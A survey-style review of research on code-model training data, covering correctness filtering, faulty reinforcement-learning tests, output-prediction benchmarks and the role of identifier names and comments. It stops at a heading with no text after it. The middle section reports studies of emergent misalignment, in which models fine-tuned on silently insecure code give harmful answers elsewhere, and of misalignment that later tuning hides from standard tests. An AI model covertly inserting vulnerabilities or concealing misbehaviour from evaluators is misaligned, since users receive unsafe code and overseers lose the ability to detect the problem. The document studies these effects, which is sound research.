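Programming contest problems are better for studying wrong logic because each comes with tests. *OpenCodeReasoning* (2025) used these tests to sort solutions written by large models, then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on either 151,251 solutions that passed or the same number that failed. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, the model scored 52.3 when trained on failed solutions and 47.0 when trained on correct ones. Training on all 445,618 solutions gave a score of 54.1. On a second benchmark, CodeContests, the scores for failed and correct solutions were almost the same, at 15.5 and 15.3.

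The failed solutions came from harder problems, so filtering for correctness also removed much of the difficult material. The result therefore doesn't show that wrong code is better training material, but it does show that a correctness filter can make the training data worse overall if the remaining problems are too easy. A wrong answer to a hard problem may contain many useful steps, as in the earlier experiments where models learned from flawed mathematical reasoning. To isolate the effect of correctness, researchers would have to compare right and wrong solutions to the same problems.

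Tests can be wrong too, and in reinforcement learning they determine which attempts earn a reward. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of software repair tasks, and found that some reject correct fixes and others accept wrong ones. Tasks that the model never solved were more likely than not to have a test that rejects correct fixes. In one sample of 40 attempts, 30 completed the task as described but received no reward.

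The worst of these tests did little direct harm. The training method compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if they all score zero. Faulty tests that let some attempts pass are more troublesome. Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves, but this doesn't remove tasks that it sometimes passes, so those faulty tests continue to influence training.

Most studies change several properties of the data at once. He and colleagues reviewed 114 papers and concluded that few isolate one property of a dataset while holding the model and the way it generates code constant. Fourteen papers link incorrect, incomplete or obsolete training code to incorrect output, and ten link vulnerable training code to vulnerable output. But the evidence ranges from controlled experiments to researchers' guesses about training sets they could not inspect. The comparisons by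 Improta and colleagues and by Fujii and colleagues are among the more controlled, but they mostly test syntax, style and known bad patterns.

The evidence has larger gaps for other qualities of code. In their review, He and colleagues found only one paper that links poorly structured training code to poorly structured output, and that paper presents the link as an interpretation of its results. They therefore treat most of the relationships as associations.

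### Insecure code and behaviour outside coding

In 2025, Betley and co-authors reported that training on faulty code can change much more than the code a model writes. They fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the models then gave harmful answers, such as praise for dictators, to questions unrelated to code. This happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. Betley and co-authors called the effect emergent misalignment.

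Fine-tuning on secure code, the first control, did not have this effect. In the second control, the user openly requested the same insecure code for a computer security class, and fine-tuning on those examples mostly did not have the effect either. But *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the requested version still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original examples.

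The code in the two versions does the same thing when it runs, so program semantics cannot explain the difference. The versions differ in how the code relates to the request. An assistant that provides vulnerable code without saying so is probably careless or hostile, while one that supplies a vulnerable example for a class is being helpful. On this account, the model learns from the examples what kind of author would write them, then imitates that author on other subjects. No example in the insecure dataset or the secure-code control is labeled as safe or unsafe, so the model must already have had some way to tell the two kinds of code apart for the datasets to have such different effects.

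*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that fine-tuning on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four models it tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, also reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. But when they fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each, only two showed a significant difference both times. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were generally more susceptible.

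Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the harmful answers appeared late in training. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task before their behaviour elsewhere changed, so stopping earlier usually avoided the problem. This suggests that a model can learn to write insecure code without first adopting a hostile character. The finding doesn't rule out the inferred-author account, which only has to explain what happens when training continues.

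The evidence for the control with requested code is weaker than the evidence for the main finding. Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model and found some support for it at the very start of training, when the first update pushed the model towards harmful answers about 7% more strongly with unrequested insecure code than with identical code presented as educational. After 375 steps, however, models trained on the unrequested insecure code gave harmful answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. This is one fairly small model, and Schreiber and Goldstein would expect little effect at that size, but the result means that the control does not hold in every case.

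Even where the control's protection holds, it can be incomplete. *Inoculation Prompting* reports that models trained on the educational version gave some harmful answers to unrelated questions when the prompt mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class. The original model gave none with the same prompt. The educational setting may therefore have confined the behaviour to similar contexts instead of preventing it.

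There are several competing explanations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow fine-tuning wears away the safety training a model already had. Schreiber and Goldstein's results are compatible with this, because models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. Research summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) instead suggests that general misbehaviour is a more stable solution than misbehaviour confined to code, and easier for training to find.

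Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal activations. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Prompting a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern, and they reject the idea that the fine-tuned model takes on such a character. The effect was about half as strong on average when the same harmful content took the form of code instead of advice.

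These results weaken the claim that the model's whole character changed, but they don't settle what role intent plays. Distance from the training data may explain which questions are affected without explaining why the model learned to answer them harmfully. The comparison that keeps the code the same and changes the request is still the most informative way to study why.

Developers can also hide the problem without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models fine-tuned on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model trained on all 10,000 gave almost no harmful answers on the standard test, but it still gave them on two of the eight questions when the prompt made the conversation look like a coding session. A test outside coding could therefore miss what a model has learned from faulty code.

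All of this concerns fine-tuning on security flaws, where nearly every example contains one. Pretraining mixes faulty code with a lot of sound code, and an off-by-one error is much weaker evidence of its author's motives than a hidden security hole. Ordinary bugs are more likely to act as signs of a careless author than of a hostile one.

Training on other text can also affect the code a model writes. *SoK* (2025), a study of security in AI coding tools, found that fine-tuning on text without any code made models write more vulnerable code, especially when the text was toxic, though the code still worked. The increase averaged 27.3% for Llama models and 9.5% for Qwen models, which had more specialised training on code. Cleaner training code therefore does not guarantee safer output if later training on other material weakens its effect.

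## Tests of whether large models can predict what code does

A model that has learned how Python behaves should be able to read an unfamiliar program and give its result, whether or not the program does what its author wanted. Output prediction tests this directly, because the model can't run the program.

### One item from CRUXEval

Much of the research on output prediction uses 800 short Python functions that Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) published in *CRUXEval*. They had a language model write about 102,000 functions, each built around a standard operation on text, lists or dictionaries, and ran them to get the right answers. They then removed any that needed heavy calculation, used random numbers or crashed. A good programmer should be able to solve each of the rest in about a minute without taking notes. Here is one of them:

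```python
def f(string):
    string_x = string.rstrip("a")
    string = string_x.rstrip("e")
    return string
```

GPT-4 had to predict what `f("xxxxaaee")` returns. The function's first step, `rstrip("a")`, removes every `a` from the end of a text, but this text ends in `e`, so the step changes nothing. The second step removes both `e`s and leaves `"xxxxaa"`. GPT-4 answered `"xxxx"`, which the function would return if its two steps were swapped.

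Every function in the benchmark is called `f`, and none was written for a user. A model therefore can't guess the answer from the function's name or confuse the intended result with the real one, so the benchmark tests only program semantics.

In January 2024, GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs in CRUXEval correctly when it answered directly and 81% when it wrote out its steps first (chain of thought). Skill at writing code did not predict these scores well. WizardCoder 34B, which its developers fine-tuned on data from GPT models, solved 73.2% of HumanEval's programming problems, compared with 53.7% for its base model. But Gu and colleagues found that it was not significantly better than its base model on CRUXEval.

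### New inputs for the same programs

The best models now get about 99% on CRUXEval. Since the benchmark has been public for years, they may have seen some of the answers. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, therefore changed the inputs. Their software altered each original input while respecting its type, then ran the function to get the new answer. They tested 14 models on 684 programs, with ten altered inputs for each. These are the results for the three proprietary models and for the best open one:

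| Model | Original inputs | Altered inputs | Programs with every input right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3% | 65.1% | 33.5% |

The open models were much less accurate, but changing the inputs lowered their accuracy by only about one point on average. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released as its flagship in December 2025, fell by almost 20 points, to below that of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano.

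The last column is the strictest measure, because a model that really follows a program should get it right on any input. GPT-5.2's 56% is well below its 99%, but far above what it would score if its errors were scattered at random. If each answer had an independent 79.6% chance of being right, the model would get all ten altered inputs right on only about 10% of programs. It evidently handled many programs reliably and failed repeatedly on others.

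Spiess and colleagues also made semantics-preserving changes to the programs, which alter their text but not their behaviour. For example, they turned `for` loops into `while` loops and inserted dead code, which has no effect on the result. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 99.2% to 95.8%, GPT-5 Nano's from 97.2% to 87.9%, and GPT-5.2's from 99.2% to 76.4%. Most open models' scores changed by less than 5 points, though Nemotron 14B's fell by nearly 11.

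Accuracy was also lower when a program made more decisions as it ran, such as loop checks or `if` conditions. Across all the models, it was 59% on runs with at most one decision and 34% on runs with more than 27. Only Gemini 3 Pro did not get worse.

### Inputs that make a program fail

Some of the altered inputs made a function raise an exception, which is how Python reports errors such as asking for the fifth item of a three-item list. Spiess and colleagues used these 834 cases as a separate test, in which a model had to name the exception or describe it recognisably.

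The original CRUXEval prompt asks for the function's output and never mentions exceptions. With that prompt, even the best models did badly. A second prompt told them what to do if the code raised an exception and included an example:

| Model | Original prompt | Prompt that mentions exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 72.0% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.8% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.6% | 98.2% |

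GPT-5.2 can't have learned the rules of Python from one instruction and one example, so most of its failures under the original prompt came from a habit of giving a value when the prompt asked for one. The strength of this habit varied with the kind of error. Under the original prompt, GPT-5.2 recognised 83% of the cases where a dictionary lacked the requested key, but only 5% of type errors, such as adding a number to a piece of text.

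A developer who asks a model what a function returns may get a plausible value for a call that crashes. For anyone working with buggy code, this tendency matters as much as a gap in knowledge would.

### Why GPT-5.2's score fell

Spiess and colleagues conclude that even frontier models lack a robust understanding of code. One of their own follow-up tests makes GPT-5.2's fall look like something else. They took a prompt that told models to consider exceptions and keep track of types, and used it on the ordinary inputs, which raise no exceptions. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano scored about the same as before. GPT-5.2 did not:

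| What GPT-5.2 received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| original programs, inputs and prompt | 99% |
| altered inputs | 79.6% |
| rewritten programs | 76.4% |
| original inputs, new prompt | 76.2% |
| altered inputs, new prompt | 76.0% |

With the new prompt, the gap between original and altered inputs almost disappears. The altered inputs are therefore not much harder in themselves. GPT-5.2 seems to have been able to solve 76% to 80% of such problems under these test conditions, and the score that needs explaining is the 99%. (Renaming the variables also brought it down to 76%.)

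Memorised answers are an obvious possible explanation, since the original questions and their prompt have been online since 2024. But it would be strange if a few extra sentences in the prompt could stop the model from recalling them. An unnoticed difference in settings between test runs would also produce this pattern. Spiess and colleagues checked whether the new prompt had made GPT-5.2 predict exceptions everywhere. They found that it did so in about 4% of the cases the model previously got right, far too few to explain a 23-point fall on the original inputs.

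Default settings probably explain why GPT-5.2 scored so far below the other two models on everything except the original questions. Many recent models can write out reasoning before they answer, and developers can choose how much. Spiess and colleagues left this setting at its default for all three proprietary models. The default is no reasoning for GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, and "high" for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* lists "medium" as the default for OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1, which include GPT-5 Nano.

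GPT-5.2 thus had to answer at once, under a prompt that forbade any extra text, while the other two could work through the program first. This difference in defaults is a simpler explanation for GPT-5 Nano's apparent robustness than OpenAI's compression of the model, which Spiess and colleagues propose as a possible cause. Their results suggest that a large model can solve about three quarters of these short problems without writing out its reasoning, but they are weak evidence about GPT-5.2's grasp of semantics when it can reason.

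### Longer runs and later models

A test from October 2026 varied the amount of reasoning on purpose. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to hard programming contest problems. Each case has four questions: the output on an input that gives a short run, the output on one that gives a longer run, and the values of chosen variables at two points in the longer run, once partway through a loop and once just after it. The models could not run code or use other tools. These are the percentages they got right:

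| Model and reasoning setting | Short run | Long run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |

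The amount of reasoning affected results more than the choice of model. With little reasoning, even GPT-5.6 Sol usually failed on programs of this size. This fits the small-model experiments, in which Transformers executed loops far more reliably when they could write out each state. But providers define their reasoning settings differently, so the size of this effect can't be compared across models.

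With high reasoning, models answered correctly for the shorter run of a Python program but incorrectly for the longer run in 339 cases, and the reverse happened in only 26. Both runs used the same program, so misreading the language cannot alone explain the failures. But the longer inputs also led to different branches and larger numbers, so Chen and colleagues do not attribute the errors to length alone.

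A model can correctly predict the result of a long run without going through every step. For example, one program reads a string of zeros and ones and adds to a running total at each character. On an input of `01` repeated 501 times, it goes through its loop 1,002 times. The totals after the first four repetitions are 2, 6, 12 and 20, which are 1 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 × 4 and 4 × 5. Continuing the pattern gives 501 × 502 = 251,502, which is what the program prints. Finding this shortcut requires a good understanding of the loop, arguably a better one than executing it requires, but it doesn't require 1,002 passes.

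Models did worse on questions about a program's state than on questions about its output, even for the same run. Contest programs solve a set problem, so a model that recognises the problem might work out the output another way, but the variables partway through a loop depend on how the programmer wrote it. The format may also matter, since a state question often asks for several values and is marked wrong if any one of them is wrong.

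Almost every model failed on a group of 30 inputs to a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The best setting answered 6 of the 120 questions correctly and the other six settings answered none, so GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning got at most 6 right. One routine can't represent all library code, but this result shows that a model can score over 90% on short runs and still be far from replacing an interpreter.

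### Giving familiar symbols new meanings

All these tests use languages that the models were trained on in enormous amounts. Another kind of test changes the rules of the language, so that a model has to work out the result from the rules given in the prompt.

As the earlier argument about Java noted, two interpreters could run the same files but give `+` different meanings. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in effect gave models the unfamiliar interpreter. Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small C-like language. The model receives a program and a complete set of formal rules for running it, and must give the final value of every variable.

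In one version, the rules swap the meanings of common operators. For example, `+` subtracts, `-` adds, and `<` means "greater than". Take a program that sets `x = 6 + 1`, then sets `y` to 1 if `x < 3` and to 2 otherwise. Under the ordinary rules, `x` is 7 and `y` is 2. Under the swapped rules, `x` is 5, and because 5 is greater than 3, `y` is 1. Another version replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the script of Caucasian Albanian, an ancient language, so that no familiar meanings can interfere.

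Thimmaiah and colleagues tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier. They used short programs adapted from human-written ones, with a median of 19 lines, and much longer random programs, with a median of 794. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Programs | Ordinary rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | short | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5 mini | short | 100 | 79 | 99 |
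| o3-mini | short | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | short | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | long, random | 69 | 39 | 47 |
| GPT-5 mini | long, random | 55 | 17 | 23 |

On short programs, swapping the meanings of familiar symbols lowered scores far more than introducing new symbols did. So the models could mostly follow unfamiliar rules, but many reverted to the usual meaning of a symbol they knew. Models without reasoning training still had this problem when they wrote out their steps. With chain of thought, Llama 3.3 70B scored 77% under the ordinary rules and 2% under the swapped ones.

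Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on learned associations instead of the rules they receive. That describes the failures fairly, but it doesn't show that the models lack program semantics. In C, `+` means addition, so a model that keeps treating it that way has learned something true about C. It fails because it doesn't apply the instruction that this language is different. The notation also made a surprising difference. When the researchers wrote the same swapped rules in another formal style, QwQ 32B scored 71% instead of 7%, while o3-mini dropped from 63% to 41%.

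The new symbols are also an imperfect test, because each rule explains its symbol in terms of ordinary arithmetic, so a model can translate the program back into something like C and run that. Still, familiarity alone does not easily explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-perfect scores on short programs. Its much lower scores on long programs suggest that it could not apply the new meanings consistently through hundreds of lines.

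In a harder task, models had to give the complete trace, including every rule the program used and every intermediate state. Seven of the 11 models never got one entirely right, even for short programs, and the best score was 35%. A single error makes the whole answer wrong, as with the traces that small models wrote.

### Asking only whether a program will fail

Models might score low on full traces because the answers are long. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) used the same language and rules but required a much shorter answer. In its task, PrEx, a model predicts whether a program runs successfully or stops with an error and, if there is an error, which numbered rule the program breaks.

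They started with 491 valid programs and made five faulty versions of each. The planted errors were a `break` outside any loop, a `continue` outside any loop, division by zero, a remainder after division by zero, and the use of an undeclared variable. Always answering that the program is valid would score 16.7%. They tested only open models, with up to 32 billion parameters. These are the results for two of the best, in percent:

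| Model | Programs | Ordinary rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | short | 98 | 71 | 88 |
| Ministral 3 14B with chain of thought | short | 99 | 78 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | long, random | 90 | 57 | 57 |
| Ministral 3 14B with chain of thought | long, random | 76 | 51 | 52 |

Much of the fall under swapped meanings may come from one operator. When `*` means division, `3045 * 0` stops the program, but a model that ignores the new rules would treat it as multiplication. Marinov and colleagues report that the models got worse at detecting division by zero under these rules. A model that missed every such case and nothing else would lose 16.7 points, which is most of Ministral's 21-point fall on short programs.

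Across all the models, however, new symbols did more harm on short programs than swapped meanings did, with median falls of 32 and 19 points respectively. This is the reverse of the result in PLSemanticsBench. The kind of error may explain it, because a model that recognises the word `break` can spot a stray one without tracing any values. The new symbols replace `break` and `continue`, whereas the swap leaves them unchanged.

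PrEx therefore tests execution less than its name suggests, and its scoring is strict. In one case, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly found that a program took a remainder after dividing by zero, but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23 and got no credit. A more worrying failure is declaring a faulty program valid, which was DeepSeek-Qwen 32B's most common kind of failure on short programs.

### Equivalent programs and rare languages

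Another way to test semantics is to ask a model whether two programs always do the same thing. This is harder than predicting one output because the model has to consider every possible input, and the programs are not equivalent if they differ on even one. For *EquiBench*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) assembled 2,400 pairs of programs in six categories and tested 17 models on them. Guesses are rarely right in output prediction, but half the pairs in each *EquiBench* category are equivalent, so a model that guesses will be right about half the time. A score therefore has to be well above 50% to mean much.

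Programming languages that few people use test a model's knowledge where its training data are scarce. Sharma and Chopra's *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests models on 80 ordinary programming problems in each of five deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Befunge-98 lays the program out on a grid and can run it in four directions. In March 2026, the best result in any of the five languages was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, compared with a top score of 100% on the same problems in Python.

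The problems were the same, so the models' difficulty came from the languages. But the test required writing code, and someone who knows what all eight Brainfuck commands do can still find it very hard to write a useful program with them. Failing the test is therefore only indirect evidence about whether the models could predict what such a program does.

Coding agents have since found a way around part of the difficulty. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, a June 2026 follow-up on four of the five languages, describes agents that use metaprogramming (writing programs that produce other programs). The agent still needs the rules of the unfamiliar language, but it can put them into a generator once instead of applying them on every line.

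### Which part of training taught the skill

Even a perfect score on programs a model had never seen would not show how it learned to predict their outputs. Large models are trained on far more than plain source files, and their developers rarely disclose everything in the training data.

Later stages of training can raise scores substantially. In tests by Spiess and colleagues, the open model Llama 3.1 8B got 36% of the original CRUXEval questions right, while a version fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, got 65%. The same treatment raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 12% to 38%. Developers can also train models directly on how code executes. Chen and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that rose from 44.6% to 73.9% when its training included execution traces.

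It is unclear how much of the gain from reasoning data comes from new knowledge. Fine-tuning may have taught the models rules they lacked, or it may have taught them to write out steps, which let them use rules they had already learned from code. The low scores before fine-tuning don't distinguish between these explanations, because a model that has learned the rules can still fail if it has to answer without writing out steps, and one that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may not answer in the required form.

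Running something like Bender and Koller's Java test on a real large model could help to separate these possibilities.

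## What names and comments contribute

Programmers have to name their functions and variables, so even code without comments contains hints about its purpose. A model that predicts a program's output correctly may have followed the code or relied partly on those names. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing only the names.

### One function, three sets of names

Here is the faulty `sum_to` again, followed by two copies that differ only in their names:

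```python
def sum_to(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        total = total + i
    return total

def f(a):
    b = 0
    for c in range(1, a):
        b = b + c
    return b

def count_even(limit):
    evens = 0
    for number in range(1, limit):
        evens = evens + number
    return evens
```

All three return 6 for the input 4. The name `sum_to` suggests that the answer should be 10, so a reader who works out that the code returns 6 can suspect a bug.

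A careful reader can still work out that `f` adds the whole numbers below `a`, but can't tell whether that is a mistake.

A reader who trusts the name `count_even` will expect an answer of 2 and be wrong about both what the code does and what it is for. If they trace the code instead, they will get the correct answer, 6, and notice that the name doesn't fit.

Renaming therefore changes the evidence about what a program is meant to do, but not what the program does. If a model relies on semantics to read code, replacing names with meaningless ones should make it worse at describing a function's purpose, but not at predicting what the function returns.

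### Taking the names away

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested both expectations. Four models summarised Python classes (bundles of related functions and data) from the ClassEval benchmark, and GPT-4o graded the summaries. Without informative names, the average score for whole classes fell from 87 to 68 out of 100. In one example, GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game from the original code but described the renamed version line by line as a series of updates to a grid.

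The average fell only from 81 to 77 on solutions to programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Variables in these programs often already have names like `a` and `n`, and many of the algorithms are standard, so a model can recognise a program's purpose from its structure.

For output prediction, Le and colleagues kept only the more complicated programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and replaced the names in four ways. Averaged over the four models, these are the percentages of outputs they predicted correctly:

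| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| original | 85 | 90 |
| numbered placeholders, such as `var1` | 81 | 83 |
| long strings of similar-looking characters | 76 | 76 |
| terms from an unrelated field, such as medicine | 83 | 81 |
| names that suggest the wrong behaviour | 81 | 87 |

Every kind of renaming lowered the average, although none changed what the programs do. Le and colleagues suspect that familiar names help models recall memorised answers. To check, they gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model answered with the output for the original input. On the contest problems, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names and twice with misleading ones. Llama 4 Maverick did it nine times with the original names and three times with misleading ones.

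But recall can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old answer on the contest problems, yet its accuracy there fell from 99% to 92% when the names were strings of similar-looking characters. These names lowered accuracy the most on both benchmarks, even though misleading names contain worse information. The models probably mixed up variables with nearly identical names, as people would. That is a weakness in following code, but it has little to do with what names mean. With so few programs, differences of a few points may also be due to chance.

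Spiess and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's accuracy on CRUXEval dropped to 76% after they renamed the variables. This result is also inconclusive, because a longer prompt lowered accuracy by almost the same amount.

### Wrong names pull answers towards their own meaning

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) looked at the direction of the errors as well as their number. They gave functions either blank names or the names from another function chosen at random. In one test, a model had to choose between two descriptions, one of the function itself and one of the function that had supplied the names. In another, it had to finish a function from its header and first few lines. These are the percentages of correct answers:

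| Model | Choosing: original | Choosing: blank | Choosing: misleading | Finishing: original | Finishing: blank | Finishing: misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 93 | 81 | 52 | 67 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99 | 99 | 73 | 62 | 58 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99 | 99 | 79 | 86 | 89 | 57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 99 | 76 | 88 | 84 | 73 |

All the models except GPT-3.5 could choose the right description without help from names. With misleading names, the same models chose the wrong description 21% to 27% of the time. The code contained enough information to answer correctly, but the names had more influence on those answers.

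Finishing a function is a less clear test, because the name of a half-written function is some of the best evidence of what its author wants. Shen and colleagues took a function that computes the mean absolute deviation of a list, the average distance of its numbers from their mean, and renamed it `even_odd_count`. GPT-3.5 went on to count even and odd numbers, although the first line computes a mean. That is wrong for the original program, but a programmer might follow the name too.

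Shen and colleagues then tried to remove the effect. They warned models that the names might be wrong, showed them examples and told them to replace the names before answering. This helped with summaries, but never closed the gap between code with original names and code with misleading ones. They also fine-tuned smaller models on code with blank names. For CodeT5, an older code model, this reduced the gap in summary scores from 11.0 to 5.9 points, partly by lowering the score on code with original names.

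The summary scores are weak evidence of understanding because they measure how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference. GPT-3.5's summaries scored 18.8 for intact code and 15.0 when Shen and colleagues randomly shuffled all the tokens in each function. They also scored 15.0 when the code was in the right order but the names were blank.

Names seem to matter most when the code leaves a question open or takes some effort to follow. In a control experiment, Shen and colleagues picked 317 variables whose type, such as text or a whole number, a reader can determine from nearby code. Giving those variables blank or misleading names changed the accuracy of three models by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

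These models are all from 2024 or earlier, but newer coding agents are still sensitive to names. In *NameTrap* (2026), six agents wrote insecure code in 31% of cases on average when names were chosen to suggest it, compared with 7% when names were neutral.

### Models and students on the same renamed code

People use names as well, so a fair judgement of models needs a human comparison. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave seven small open models the same 20 short functions that 50 computer science students had worked on in an earlier study. The task was to predict a function's output. These are the percentages of correct answers for the students, by programming experience, and for the two best models:

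| Group or model | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| beginners | 34 | 27 | 26 |
| intermediate | 45 | 43 | 38 |
| experts | 40 | 44 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B | 64 | 64 | 52 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 45 | 44 | 34 |

Removing informative names did not affect either model's score, but misleading names lowered both scores by 11 or 12 points. Most of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B's drop was in JavaScript, where its score fell from 58% to 38%, compared with a fall from 70% to 65% in Python.

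The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the original ones, perhaps because they stopped trusting the names and traced the code. But the percentages are consistent with 17 correct answers out of 42 with the original names and 15 out of 27 with misleading ones, so the improvement could easily be chance. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B was the only model to improve with misleading names, from 9% to 13%, and it did just as well with uninformative names.

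The comparison also understates what the models could do. Their scores are averages over 21 kinds of prompt, including some designed to hinder them, for example by limiting an answer to 50 tokens.

### Correct comments beside wrong names

A more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, sometimes used a wrong name and described the code correctly in the same answer. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) started with a JavaScript program that lays out a network diagram by making its points push one another apart. Guzmán Lorenzo renamed the force that separates the points to `attraction` and the damping that slows them to `amplification`, obfuscated the program (made it hard to read without changing what it does), and asked Opus 4.6 to restore readable code.

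In one experiment, both wrong names appeared in the restored code in all 12 runs, even when the prompt warned that names might be deliberately false and asked the model to check them against the algorithm. Yet the model also described the operation correctly in 15 of 17 runs, for instance by writing a comment about the strength of repulsion next to the variable `attraction`. Guzmán Lorenzo scored those comments alone, knowing which names were false, so the count of 15 is less certain than the count of 12.

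Asking for a fresh implementation, rather than for more care, worked much better. The name `attraction` then appeared in one of five runs and `amplification` in none. A second program, which finds the shortest path across a grid, gave similar results. Even `invoice`, used as the name for a distance estimate, remained in all five restoration runs.

This is poor evidence that the model misunderstood the program. Someone who restores a document usually keeps the original wording, mistakes included, and Opus 4.6 corrected wrong names in every test where it read the code before obfuscation. The result does show that a wrong name in a model's output doesn't reveal what the model has worked out about the code.

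Probes give more direct evidence that models infer what variables do. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) trained probes to recognise a variable's role, such as stepping through a sequence. It scored them by how often they ranked a variable with the role above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Replacing the variable's name with a neutral one lowered the probes' scores by less than 0.02, to about 0.88. A classifier that used only the name fell from 0.60 to 0.49. But the other names and the comments stayed in place, so the probes may have relied partly on them.

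### Adding comments to the training data

All of these tests change the input to a trained model. To find out what comments contribute to learning, researchers have to change the training data.

Song, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Code Needs Comments*, continued the training of Llama 2 7B on Python code, using 40 billion tokens in each run. One version of the code had no comments. Another had its original comments, which made up 22% of its characters (not counting spaces). For a third, a model added more, bringing the share to 33%. These are the percentages of problems solved on HumanEval and MBPP:

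| Further training | HumanEval, one attempt | HumanEval, ten attempts | MBPP, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12.3 | 23.7 | 20.8 |
| code without comments | 16.5 | 34.2 | 19.0 |
| code with original comments | 17.1 | 39.1 | 20.4 |
| code with generated comments added | 23.2 | 38.8 | 29.2 |

With one attempt per problem, the programmers' own comments changed the score by only one HumanEval problem. They helped more when the model had ten attempts. The generated comments gave a clear gain with one attempt but none with ten. They may have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, without enabling it to solve more.

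Part of that gain probably came from the model that wrote the comments. It was a version of Code Llama, which was better at coding than Llama 2, and it had been trained to write comments on about 4,400 examples by GPT-4. But Code Llama also improved on HumanEval when it was trained on comments it had generated. Adding them to a filtered half of the data raised its score from 33.5% to 39.0%, although its MBPP score fell from 44.8% to 43.0%. Adding them to the full data made no difference to its HumanEval score.

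Generated comments can also misstate what code is for. Song and colleagues show a failed example with code for a puzzle called "Save the Prisoner", which involves handing out sweets around a circle. The model's comments instead describe prisoners who stand in a circle and await execution, one per minute. A model trained on this example would get correct Python with a false description of its purpose.

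It takes less work to select files by how many comments they already contain. In *SantaCoder* (2023), this made little difference compared with a filter that removed near-duplicates. For Python, the scores with one attempt per problem were 14% and 13% on HumanEval, and 30% and 31% on MBPP. Selecting by comments also discards undocumented code that might have taught the model something else.

### Training models to restore missing names

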